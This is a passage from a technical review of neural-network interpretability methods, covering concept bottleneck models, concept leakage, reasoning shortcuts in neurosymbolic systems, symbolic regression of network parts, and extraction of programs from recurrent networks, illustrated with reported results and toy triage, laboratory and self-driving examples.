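Sreedharan and colleagues ran two kinds of study with students. In the first, 20 people compared an explanation that included the missing condition with one that gave only the failed action and where it failed. Nineteen preferred the explanation with the missing condition, although they rated its completeness only 3.5 out of 5 on average. The comparison is rather weak because the alternative gave no reason for the failure.

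Another 20 people compared explanations of cost with a list of what each action had cost. The number who preferred the concepts is 16 in the main results but 14 in the appendix. The difference matters in such a small group. If people had no preference, 16 or more would choose the concepts 0.6 per cent of the time, and 14 or more would do so 5.8 per cent of the time.

The second kind of study measured whether explanations help people solve a task. Students played the version of Sokoban with the required switch, without knowing the rule. After each forbidden action, one group learned which condition was missing. The other group saw a *saliency map*, an image that highlights the areas that most affect an AI agent's evaluation of the position.

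| Explanation | People | Average time | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the maps did include the switch in the highlighted area. Highlighting the switch suggests that it matters, but doesn't show that the player must turn it on before pushing. The group that received concepts had in effect learned the rule that made the puzzle difficult. So the study is good evidence that people learn how a task works from symbols, but it did not test whether symbols help people predict what an AI agent will do.

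### A model of the task

The symbols a robot needs depend on its skills. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses a room by driving to the middle of a wall. It needs symbols like "at the left wall". If the same robot follows the walls until it reaches a corner, it needs "in the lower left corner" instead, although the room hasn't changed. With most of these methods, somebody has to choose the skills first. Keller and colleagues avoid this, but the skills in their method still reflect how the people in the demonstrations divided up the work.

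The symbols are also hard to name reliably. Ajith and Chamzas's solver used 35 symbols for the table, and nothing in the method ensures that any of them corresponds to a concept people have. An expert can try to name them from pictures, as with the components of a sparse autoencoder, but may get some names wrong without affecting the plans.

The most serious limit of using these symbols in a readable model of a network is that they describe the task, and may omit features the network relies on. Suppose a network learned by trial and error to leave rooms, and every room with red walls happened to have an open door. It might learn to walk straight ahead whenever it sees red. In a red room with a shut door, it would walk into the door, while a model built from planning symbols would predict that it takes the key. Describing this fault requires a symbol for wall colour, which was left out because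 planning does not need it.

The network may also lack symbols that planning requires. The proof concerns an agent that can judge every possible plan, but a network trained for one goal can succeed with fewer symbols. If the door were always shut at the start, the network could take the key, open the door and walk through in a fixed order without ever representing whether the door is open. Even a network that represents everything the task requires may choose badly, like the chess network that found winning sacrifices and then played a safer move.

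Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Their explanations are sound only if the agent acts on its model of the task. If it doesn't, users may trust the agent too much. An explanation can still correctly show them that one plan is better than another, whatever led the agent to its choice.

Planning symbols are most useful to researchers studying a trained network as a list of hypotheses. Each symbol identifies a condition that a competent agent has to respect, and researchers can intervene on the network to test whether it uses that condition. If changing the network's representation of whether a door is open doesn't change its next action, they have either missed another copy of that information or found a fault. The list leaves out features that planning doesn't require, such as wall colour, so researchers also need methods that start from the network to find what it uses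 but shouldn't.

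## Building models that must decide through expert concepts

Planning symbols describe what a competent agent should take into account, but a trained network may decide on some other basis. Researchers can try to prevent this by building a *concept bottleneck model*, which can decide only through concepts that experts chose. Its first stage turns the input into scores for those concepts, and its second stage turns the scores into a decision. People therefore know where to look for each concept's role before training starts.

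### Two stages and an expert's correction

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this design from older systems for recognising faces and animals. For an input *x*, the model computes

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

where *ĉ* contains one score per concept and *ŷ* is the decision. Each training example needs the input, the right answer *y* and an expert's label *c*ⱼ for every concept *j*. If *L*_Y measures the error in the answer and *L*_C the error in a concept, there are three ways to train the two stages:

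- **Independent:** *f* minimises *L*_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*) using the expert's labels, while *g* separately minimises Σⱼ *L*_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ).
- **Sequential:** *g* trains first, in the same way, and *f* then minimises *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) using *g*'s scores.
- **Joint:** both stages together minimise *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ *L*_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ).

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts relative to predicting the answer. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer whose units have no assigned meaning.

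Suppose the second stage of such a triage model computes score = 3 × chest pain + fever − 2, where a positive score means urgent. For one patient, the first stage gives chest pain 0.2 and fever 0.9, so the score is −0.5 and the patient waits. A doctor who sees that the model missed the chest pain can set it to 1 and rerun the second stage. The score becomes 1.9, and the model now classifies the patient as urgent.

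Koh and colleagues tested this approach on about 36,000 knee X-rays. Their model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. Its typical error was between 0.42 and 0.44, depending on which of three training methods they used, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Replacing just two of the ten feature scores with radiologists' values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In a second task, which used 112 attributes such as wing colour to identify 200 bird species, the jointly trained model misidentified 19.9 per cent of birds and the models trained by the other two methods about 24 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

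Linear probes trained to find the same concepts in the ordinary networks made about three times as many mistakes on bird attributes as the bottleneck models did. An expert may therefore not find the concepts they want in a finished network, and would do better to train the network to use them if that is still possible.

Correcting concept scores did not always help. With λ at 0.01, the knee model graded X-rays well, but replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. The second stage evidently used the "bone spur" score as a measure of something other than bone spurs. Independent training gave slightly worse results without corrections but the best results when experts corrected all ten concepts, because its second stage had learned from true values.

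### Readable formulas for the second stage

A bottleneck does not make the second stage readable. For the knee X-rays it was itself a small neural network. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, replace it with a short list of formulas, which they call experts, and a selector that chooses among them for each input:

*p*(*y*, *c* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *x*) Σₘ *p*(*m* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *c*, *t*ₘ)

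Here *t*ₘ is formula number *m*, and *p*(*m* | *x*) is the probability that the selector picks it. In one version, every formula is a weighted sum of the concepts. In the other, a search program builds the formulas from the operations the user allows.

The result depends heavily on which operations the search can use. In a task that involved predicting a pendulum's horizontal position from a picture, the search recovered the true formula, 8 sin θ + 10, when it could use sines.

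| Second stage | Average error | Size (symbols in the formulas) |
|---|---|---|
| Only + and − | 3.80 | 3 |
| +, − and × | 2.12 | 19 |
| Full set, including sine | 0.46 | 6 |
| Small neural networks | 0.46 | 706 |

If a user rules out sines as too difficult, the search produces a less accurate formula, which is also longer if multiplication is allowed. The search also recovered the true formula for a set of arithmetic word problems, and nearly always did so for sums with handwritten digits. It did not recover the true formula for a fourth task, which involved an exponential.

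Logical rules of the form "*A* and *B* and *C*" failed almost completely on tasks with over 100 concepts. De Santis and colleagues explain that one wrong concept makes the whole rule fail. If each concept is right 97 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all the conditions are right in 74 per cent of cases for a rule with ten conditions, but in only 3 per cent for a rule with 112. Weighted sums performed well because a single error only shifts the total.

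De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is still a black box. This matters because the selector reads the raw input. A triage model could have two formulas, one that always gives "urgent" and one that never does. Anyone could read both formulas, but the selector would determine every decision and the concepts would have no role. Real formulas are less extreme, but an expert should still check how much of the variation in decisions comes from the choice of formula.

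### Training concepts to have their own effects

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCW-Net, a wrapper that adds a bottleneck to an existing network. CCW-Net leaves the trained network unchanged and converts the activity in the network's last hidden layer into one vector per concept. Each vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in this case. A new output layer computes the decision from these vectors alone.

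Its training borrows from mediation analysis, which economists and epidemiologists use to divide a cause's total effect among the intermediate steps it works through. Let *h*(*M*) be the output for a set of concept vectors *M*, and *h*(0) the output when all of them are zero. The effect of concept *j* alone is

Δⱼ = *h*(only *M*ⱼ) − *h*(0)

Three of the training penalties enforce the following conditions:

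- **Sufficiency:** *h*(0) plus the effects of the concepts that are present equals the right output.
- **Independence:** the effects of all the concepts add up to *h*(*M*) − *h*(0).
- **Necessity:** if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that represents its presence leaves the output unchanged.

An optional fourth penalty prevents one of the present concepts from doing all the work.

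The necessity condition is poorly suited to expert correction. A doctor who marks a fever that the model missed expects the score to change, but this penalty trains the model to ignore a fever vector inserted into a case without fever. The condition makes more sense in one of Rountree and colleagues' tasks, in which one aircraft follows another. Its concepts come in opposite pairs, such as "climb" and "dive", so inserting the absent one creates a situation that can't occur.

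They measured what share of the effect on the output came from concepts that were actually present:

| Task | CCW-Net | Same design without the penalties | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving round a track | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying birds | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

In the flying task, two of the four concepts are present at any time, so an even spread over all four would give 50 per cent. In the driving task, one of three is present, so an even spread would give 33 per cent. The earlier designs nevertheless identified the concepts with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its design, in which a vector of length zero contributes nothing. The penalties add a few percentage points.

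For flying and driving, the measure counts how far a concept's vector moves the output when another concept changes but the concept's own label stays the same. A high share therefore shows that absent concepts have little effect, but not that present concepts act only through what their names describe. When a climb turned into a dive, the vector for "lead pursuit" also moved the controls, although the aircraft was in lead pursuit both times, so the vector must have contained something besides its label.

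The wrapper can also fail to match the behaviour it should reproduce. In the driving task, CCW-Net's squared error in steering, throttle and brake was about 28 times that of the earlier design, though both got round the track. The wrapper is also sensitive to labelling errors. When Rountree and colleagues made 10 per cent of the concept labels wrong in the flying task, the share of the effect from present concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent. Concept accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the drop.

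### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, too many for any expert to label by hand. The company Guide Labs announced a concept-based language model in February 2026. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the model as the first that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also by Guide Labs, gives a fuller technical account. Guide Labs used language models to tag millions of documents and a program to merge the tags into 33,732 concepts. An automatic annotator then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text, one passage at a time.

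The concept module sits between the main network and the output layer. It splits the activity *h* at each position into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε, where *k̂* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ

The number *k*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of named concept *i*, and *K*ᵢ is the direction the model has learned for it. The second part, *û*, has the same form but uses about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without names. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two parts miss. Since the output layer is linear, the score of a possible next token *y* splits in the same way:

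score(*y*) = *k̂ · W*_y + *û · W*_y + ε · *W*_y

For example, the named concept "risk" contributes exactly *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*_y) to the score of the word "losses", so nobody has to estimate its direct effect. But the main network's computation of *k*ᵢ is as opaque as any other language model's.

In the equation, *û* and ε also reach the output, so Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates the module's effect when it describes the module as forcing every prediction through concepts that humans can interpret. Guide Labs found that concepts made up 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the named concepts' share could be much lower. Removing ε would have raised the figure to 100 per cent by definition, but the company kept ε because the model performed clearly worse without it.

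In a blind test of 34 concepts, eight people rated how well different names fitted each concept's most typical words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. These ratings support the names as descriptions of the training text, but the test did not check whether the model's own *k*ᵢ follows the same meaning.

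Guide Labs got mixed results when it steered the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts and had another language model rate the texts from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They think this happened because the model was not steered during training, and they added a steering phase afterwards. An exact formula for a concept's direct contribution to one token evidently does not guarantee control over a whole text. In the triage test described earlier, switching off the model's hazard concepts also did no better than switching off random ones.

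The concept module makes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the model's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of those of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Results from smaller versions suggest that the loss in performance stays roughly constant as models grow, so it is a weak reason to reject such designs.

### Questions and corrections in logic

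Wagner and Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, use a network without a bottleneck. They train probes for a user's concepts and treat each probe's output as the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a statement is true. A system called Logic Tensor Networks then calculates the truth of whole formulas. For an image classifier, they asked whether everything horse-like and striped counts as a zebra:

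for all *x*: equid(*x*) ∧ stripe(*x*) → zebra(*x*)

Over 3,000 images, the answer was 0.98. The classifier therefore mistook a quagga, an extinct, brown-striped relative of the zebra, for a zebra. To correct this, Wagner and Garcez wrote a rule that a striped, horse-like animal that isn't black and white is not a zebra. They added the rule to the training loss, and after five more rounds of training its truth value rose from 0.09 to 0.94. The quagga's zebra score fell to 0.08, and the network still recognised it as striped and horse-like. The same approach can impose fairness, for example by requiring that men and women in the same risk class receive the same credit decisions.

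Like any probe, the query can show only that the readings occur together. Even with a truth value of 0.98, the classifier might recognise zebras by their ears. The correction is more valuable because it changes what the network does. However, training can make the new rule true in two ways. The network can stop classifying the quagga as a zebra, or it can start reading brown stripes as black and white, so that the rule no longer applies to the quagga. The low zebra score shows that the network made the intended change for this image, but the rule did not require that change.

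### When a score contains more than its name

A concept score is a number with decimals, and the decimals can carry information. Suppose a triage model has only one concept, fever, and its first stage gives these scores:

| Fever | Chest pain | Fever score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the fever score is right for every patient. But if the second stage classifies patients with scores of 0.3 and 0.9 as urgent, the model actually decides by chest pain. Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it through mutual information, *I*, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

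*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *Ĉ* is the score, *C* the true concept and *Y* the right answer. If the four kinds of patient are equally common and only chest pain is urgent, true fever reveals nothing about urgency (0 bits), while the fever score reveals everything (1 bit). A score can also leak information about other concepts.

Joint training encourages this leakage. With the usual logarithmic loss, the imperfect fever scores in the table add an average loss of 0.23 per patient. Without any information about chest pain, the second stage could do no better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.69. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is greater than 3, and a larger λ would only lead to subtler codes, such as 0.98 and 0.99 instead of 0.7 and 0.9. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the problem more generally. Training makes a score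 *sufficient*, meaning it contains all the information about its concept, but does not make it *minimal*, meaning it contains nothing else.

Leakage makes expert corrections unreliable. If the model gives a fever score of 0.1 to a patient who has a fever but no chest pain, a doctor would correct the score to 1. The closest value that the second stage was trained on is 0.9, which encodes chest pain, so it would probably classify the patient as urgent, as if the doctor had entered chest pain.

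Some designs bypass the concepts more openly. *CLMN* (Yang, 2025) describes a system for restaurant reviews that derives logical rules from concepts such as food and service. But its final prediction also uses the original features of the text, because the rules alone performed badly, so the rules don't fully determine the answer they are meant to explain. The remainder in Steerling-8B and the selector in the mixture of experts are similar bypasses, though Guide Labs at least measures what passes through the remainder.

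### Detecting and reducing leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives two tests of whether a model decides through its concepts. In one, researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and retrain the model. The labels then carry no information about the images, so a model that passes should do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent for ten classes. In the other, they replace all of a trained model's concept scores with the true concepts. If accuracy drops, the model was using other information in the scores. In these tests, a popular design that needs no expert labels leaked heavily, because its second stage gets information about the classes from the exact concept scores.

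Neither test is conclusive alone. Shuffling shows what information a design can leak, but researchers must retrain the model to run the test, so they aren't testing the one they want to use. Accuracy can also drop in the second test because the second stage was trained only on uncertain scores and handles exact zeros and ones badly, as Koh and colleagues noted about their own models.

A direct measurement of leakage is informative only if someone first checks that the model's decision depends on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more information each concept score carries about the answer than the true concept does. This leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. It was 0.098 for concept embedding models, as expected, since they give each concept a whole vector and so have more room for extra information. Another design, ECBM, had leakage of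 only 0.002, but it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't need to carry any extra information.

Rountree and colleagues' bird experiment provides another sign of leakage. They set each attribute in an ordinary concept bottleneck model to absent in turn. Of the resulting changes in the output, 58.4 per cent came from attributes that were already labelled absent. Setting those attributes to zero would have changed nothing if their scores had already been zero. Wrong predictions explain part of this, but the model got only 2.3 per cent of attributes wrong.

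The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. In the fever example, this removes all information about chest pain. With many concepts, a model could still encode extra information by predicting some of them incorrectly, but that would lower its concept accuracy. Independent training also helps, because a second stage trained on true labels never learns to use extra information in the decimals. Guide Labs used a weaker form of this in pretraining, randomly replacing the model's own concepts with the annotated ones at least half of the time. A third approach penalizes any information in a score beyond its concept.

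These remedies usually reduce accuracy when the experts' list is incomplete. The fever model needs information about chest pain, which it can't get without leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage isn't always harmful. That seems right for a model that only has to be accurate. If a model is supposed to show people how it decides, adding "chest pain" to the list is better, and the drop in accuracy after rounding is a useful sign that something is missing.

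### When the rule is right and the concepts are wrong

Suppose a model has no leaks, its scores are exactly 0 or 1, and its second stage is a rule that an expert wrote. We then know the role of every concept. But labelling concepts is expensive, so developers often train the first stage only on the final answers, leaving it to infer the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews how this can lead to *reasoning shortcuts*, in which the model follows the rule and gets the answers right, but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

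A laboratory might flag a sample for review if exactly one of two tests is positive. The rule is *y* = *c*₁ XOR *c*₂, and a network has to read each result from a photograph of a test strip. Suppose it reads both tests backwards:

| True *c*₁, *c*₂ | Right answer | Network's *c*₁, *c*₂ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

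The model gets every answer right while getting every concept wrong. More data of the same kind would not help, because the training error is already zero. If a technician noticed that the first test was wrong and corrected only that one, a right answer would become wrong. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) deals with this kind of damage from correcting only some of the concepts.

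Marconato and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians, the car still stops whenever it should. Asked why it stopped for a child on the road, it would report a red light. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts in a new rule, such as one that lets the car drive on in an emergency if there are no pedestrians:

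| Situation in an emergency | Network's concepts | Car | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, green light | Red light, no pedestrian | Drives on | Stop |
| Red light, empty road | Pedestrian, no red light | Stops | Drive on |

So knowing a concept's role in a decision does not establish its meaning, just as a correct label did not establish fever's role in the toy triage network. Formal proofs have the same problem. Someone could validly prove that the car stops whenever its "pedestrian" variable is 1, but if that variable actually tracks red lights, the proof does not show that the car stops for pedestrians.

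An interchange intervention can expose this mistake. Researchers run the model on an image of an empty road, but replace its "pedestrian" score with the score from an image that contains only a red light. The rule predicts that the car will drive on, because neither image contains a pedestrian, but the car stops. Researchers must know what the two images contain to make that prediction, so this test also needs some concept labels.

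### When shortcuts exist

Let β(*c*) be the answer that the rule gives for a combination of concepts *c*, and let α(*c*) be the combination that the network reports instead. The network's mistake is invisible if

β(α(*c*)) = β(*c*) for every combination *c* in the training data

We can therefore count shortcuts. With XOR, two combinations lead to each answer, so for each of the four true combinations the network can report either of two and still answer correctly. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible readings, of which 15 are wrong. With "pedestrian or red light", one combination lets the car drive on and three make it stop, which gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which 26 are wrong. In one of the wrong readings, the network reports a red light whenever the car must stop and never reports a pedestrian.

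Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine whether shortcuts exist. One is the rule, since shortcuts couldn't exist if it gave each combination a different answer. Another is the training data. In their example, a network learns to read handwritten digits from sums, and sees only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 and 3 + 3 = 6 would rule out any misreading of the four digits, if the same network reads every digit. The other two factors are which readings the network can learn and what the training loss rewards.

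Marconato and colleagues describe four well-known ways of combining networks with logic. Models of all four types can learn shortcuts, so switching from one type to another doesn't solve the problem. The four types treat the rule as a layer, a penalty, fuzzy logic or a source of provisional concept labels.

### Which remedies work

Several remedies from their review restrict the network's possible readings, and for the two small rules it is easy to count how many wrong ones survive:

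| Added restriction | XOR | Pedestrian or red light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Different combinations must stay distinguishable | 3 | 5 |
| A second rule uses the same concepts | 3 | 3 |
| Each concept has its own network and its own input | 1 | 0 |

Researchers can impose the first restriction by requiring another network to rebuild the input from the concepts. This rules out readings that merge two situations, but it doesn't rule out either of the main examples, because neither reading two tests backwards nor swapping pedestrians and red lights loses information.

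A second rule is more effective against them. In the count for the laboratory, this rule gives an additional answer that is 1 only if both tests are positive. A network that reads both tests backwards would then fail on every sample with two equal results. In the count for the car, the second rule is that a horn should sound whenever there is a pedestrian, which would expose the exchange immediately. Three other wrong readings remain in both cases. For instance, the car's network could still miss red lights when a pedestrian is present.

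Separate networks work best in this count, but only if their inputs are also separate. This is easy to arrange for two test strips in two photographs, but a car's camera shows pedestrians and traffic lights in the same image, so a network meant to detect pedestrians could still learn to use the lights. Even separate networks can reverse the results of both test strips, though a single labelled strip would rule that out.

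Labelling the concepts directly is the most dependable remedy, but developers were trying to avoid that work. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective method that doesn't require much labelling. With less labelling, researchers can still expose the ambiguity by training several networks that all get the answers right but differ in their concepts as much as possible. If half of them predict a positive test and the other half a negative one, the average is 0.5, and a user can see that the training data fit both readings. An expert can then label the ambiguous examples first, since the average doesn't show which reading is right. For the car, these would be scenes with pedestrians at a green light or a red light on an empty road.

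## Turning a trained network into a formula, rule or program

A hospital with a working triage network may not want to rebuild it around a concept bottleneck. After doctors define the network's concepts and researchers test which ones matter, someone still has to write down how the concepts combine into a decision.

A formula works well when a few quantities determine a score. A task that depends on earlier inputs, such as adding two long numbers digit by digit, needs a program with variables that change at every step. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, suits a policy that chooses among a few actions. If experts already have a theory of the decision, they may do best to write the model themselves and use the network to find the model's mistakes. Whatever the form, researchers can run the network on any input, including made-up patients, which they can't do with past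 records.

### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression fixes the shape of a formula and fits its numbers. *Symbolic regression* searches for the shape as well. SymTorch, a software library that Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) introduced in *SymTorch*, applies it to trained networks. The library records what goes into and comes out of some part of a network, then passes the pairs to a search program called PySR, which works roughly like this:

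1. PySR keeps several separate populations of formulas.
2. It picks a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compares them on a mixture of accuracy and brevity. The better one usually wins.
3. It copies the winner and changes the copy, for instance by replacing a plus sign, adding a term or exchanging parts with another formula.
4. After many rounds, it simplifies the formulas, adjusts their constants and moves some of them to other populations.

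The length of a formula is the number of variables, constants and operations in it, so 2 × *C* has length 3. PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length, and recommends the one with the highest value of

score = −log(error / previous error) / (length − previous length)

where "previous" refers to the next shorter formula on the list. The score is high when a little extra length removes a large share of the error.

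This rule can discard a concept that matters for only a few patients. Suppose a triage network's output is approximately a sum, with chest pain (*C*) adding 2, being an infant (*I*) with a fever (*F*) adding 1, and other influences contributing about 0.02. Of all patients, 30 per cent have chest pain and 1 per cent are infants with a fever.

| Formula | Length | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
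| 0 | 1 | 0.62 | |
| 2 × *C* | 3 | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| 2 × *C* + *F* × *I* | 7 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

PySR would select the second formula, so the readable model would omit fever. A doctor should therefore look at the whole list, not just the selected formula.

The recommended formula can also be too long. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to do sums and searched for formulas that matched its answers. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the list, but the rule chose a more complicated one. For multiplying *x*₀ by *x*₁ it chose

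*x*₁(*x*₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin *x*₀))

They read the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. That may be right in some cases, but the sine changes sharply from one three-digit number to the next, so this term could be fitting scattered mistakes. Length is also a crude measure of readability, since sin(sin *x*) counts as being as short as *x* + 2.

The search takes exponentially longer as the number of variables grows, so it helps to divide the network into parts and find a formula for each. In one experiment, a network learned to predict how particles move. One part computed a message for each pair of particles, and another turned the sum of a particle's messages into its acceleration. If each part had 1,000 candidate formulas, searching the parts separately would mean trying 2,000 formulas instead of a million combinations. Searching this way recovered the true law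 for all four kinds of force in the experiment, including gravity and springs, whereas a search on the raw data failed.

The structure of the network in that experiment already matched the physics. Tan and colleagues also cite a study in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, accurately predicted the motion of planets. Formulas fitted to the transformers' predictions gave different laws of force for different samples, and none was Newton's. Symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not the network follows one, so researchers should repeat the search on separate samples and distrust a formula that keeps changing.

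### Formulas inside a language model

SymTorch can also replace part of a network with the formula that describes it. Tan and colleagues did this with three of the 28 MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each block receives 1,536 numbers, far too many for the formula search, so they kept only the 32 directions in which the input varied most and the 8 in which the output varied most. They then fitted one formula to each of the 8 outputs.

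The altered model processed 8.3 per cent more text per second, but predicted it considerably worse. The usual measure is *perplexity*,

exp(−average of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always hesitated evenly between ten tokens would have a perplexity of 10.

| What the three blocks did | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Worked as normal | 10.62 |
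| Worked as normal on compressed inputs, with compressed outputs | 13.73 |
| Followed the formulas | 13.76 |
| Passed their input on unchanged | 17.59 |

Perplexity rose by 30 per cent, so the model typically gave the right token about 77 per cent of the probability it had given before. The compression caused almost all the increase. Keeping only the directions that vary most is a risky way to compress, because a concept can be important and still account for little of the variation, as Lampinen and colleagues showed in small networks.

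Tan and colleagues present this as a demonstration and accept that other ways to speed up models may be better. They switched off the cache that language models normally use to avoid repeating work, so the gain in ordinary use could be different. They also fitted and tested the formulas on text from the same collection, and expect the loss could be greater on other text.

The variables in each formula are directions that nobody has named, so a doctor could follow the arithmetic without learning anything about the decision. For someone who wants a readable model, this is a bigger problem than the perplexity. The formulas would be more useful if their inputs were expert-defined concepts whose roles researchers had already tested.

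### From hidden states to Python

A formula with no memory can't describe a network that keeps track of what it has seen. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted whole programs from recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. Max Tegmark, who had earlier proposed extracting verifiable code from networks, was a co-author. At each step, such a network computes

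*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), *y*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is the new item, *h*ₜ is the hidden state that serves as the network's memory, and *y*ₜ is the output. Their method, MIPS, has five steps:

1. Train networks of various sizes and look for the smallest one that gets every test answer right.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and round any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
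3. Group the hidden states into clusters. If there are only finitely many, the network is a *finite-state machine*, and a table can list the next state and the output for every combination of state and input.
4. Label each state with bits or whole numbers. States at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are multiples of 1.5 plus 0.2, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5.
5. Find short formulas that reproduce the tables, and put them into a loop in Python.

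When a network learned to add binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS turned them into a program that keeps a carry, *b*, and reads one digit from each number, *c* and *d*:

- The next output digit is 1 if an odd number of *b*, *c* and *d* are 1.
- The next carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

This is how people add on paper. The researchers used a program verifier to prove that this method adds any two binary numbers correctly, which they could not have proved by testing the network on examples. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still make a mistake on some untested input.

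MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 are failures of extraction. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. In some cases noise put a few wrong entries in the tables, which prevented the search from finding a formula. In others, such as reporting the most frequent number so far, the network used a continuous quantity, so there was no finite set of states to list.

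GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Language models have since become much better at programming, so that comparison is out of date. Still, a program written from examples and a program extracted from the network can both pass every test, and comparing their outputs won't show which one describes the network's own steps.

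Extracting a program from a network's internals doesn't guarantee readable variables either. For a network that adds up the last five numbers it has seen, MIPS without its second step produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 472, whose output was 483 minus one of its variables. An expert could not name any of the variables in that program. With the second step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them, so an expert could name every variable.

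### Symbols behind a translation task

In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) looked for structure in a network that translates commands into actions. For example, it translates "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump. The first part of the network converts a command into a list of 100 numbers, and the second part produces the actions from that list. The researchers tried to rebuild the list as a sum of contributions, one per word, each depending on the word and its role in the command.

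Obvious roles, such as a word's position from the left, worked badly. When the researchers replaced the network's 100 numbers with sums based on role schemes that people had designed, the second part produced the right actions at most 44 per cent of the time. With roles that another network had learned, it was right 94.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then studied the learned roles and wrote an algorithm that predicts them. When they changed the internal numbers according to the scheme, the actions changed as expected. An expert who had tested only the obvious roles would have concluded that the network had no such structure.

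A transformer is harder to convert this way because it doesn't compress everything it has read into one hidden state. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the task easier by training small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. One of them closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The few connections involved carry out a procedure that a person can write as a few lines of code: detect the opening mark, record whether it is single or double, retrieve that record at the end of the string, and output the same kind of mark. But the sparsity comes from training, so the method doesn't apply directly to a dense network that has already been trained.

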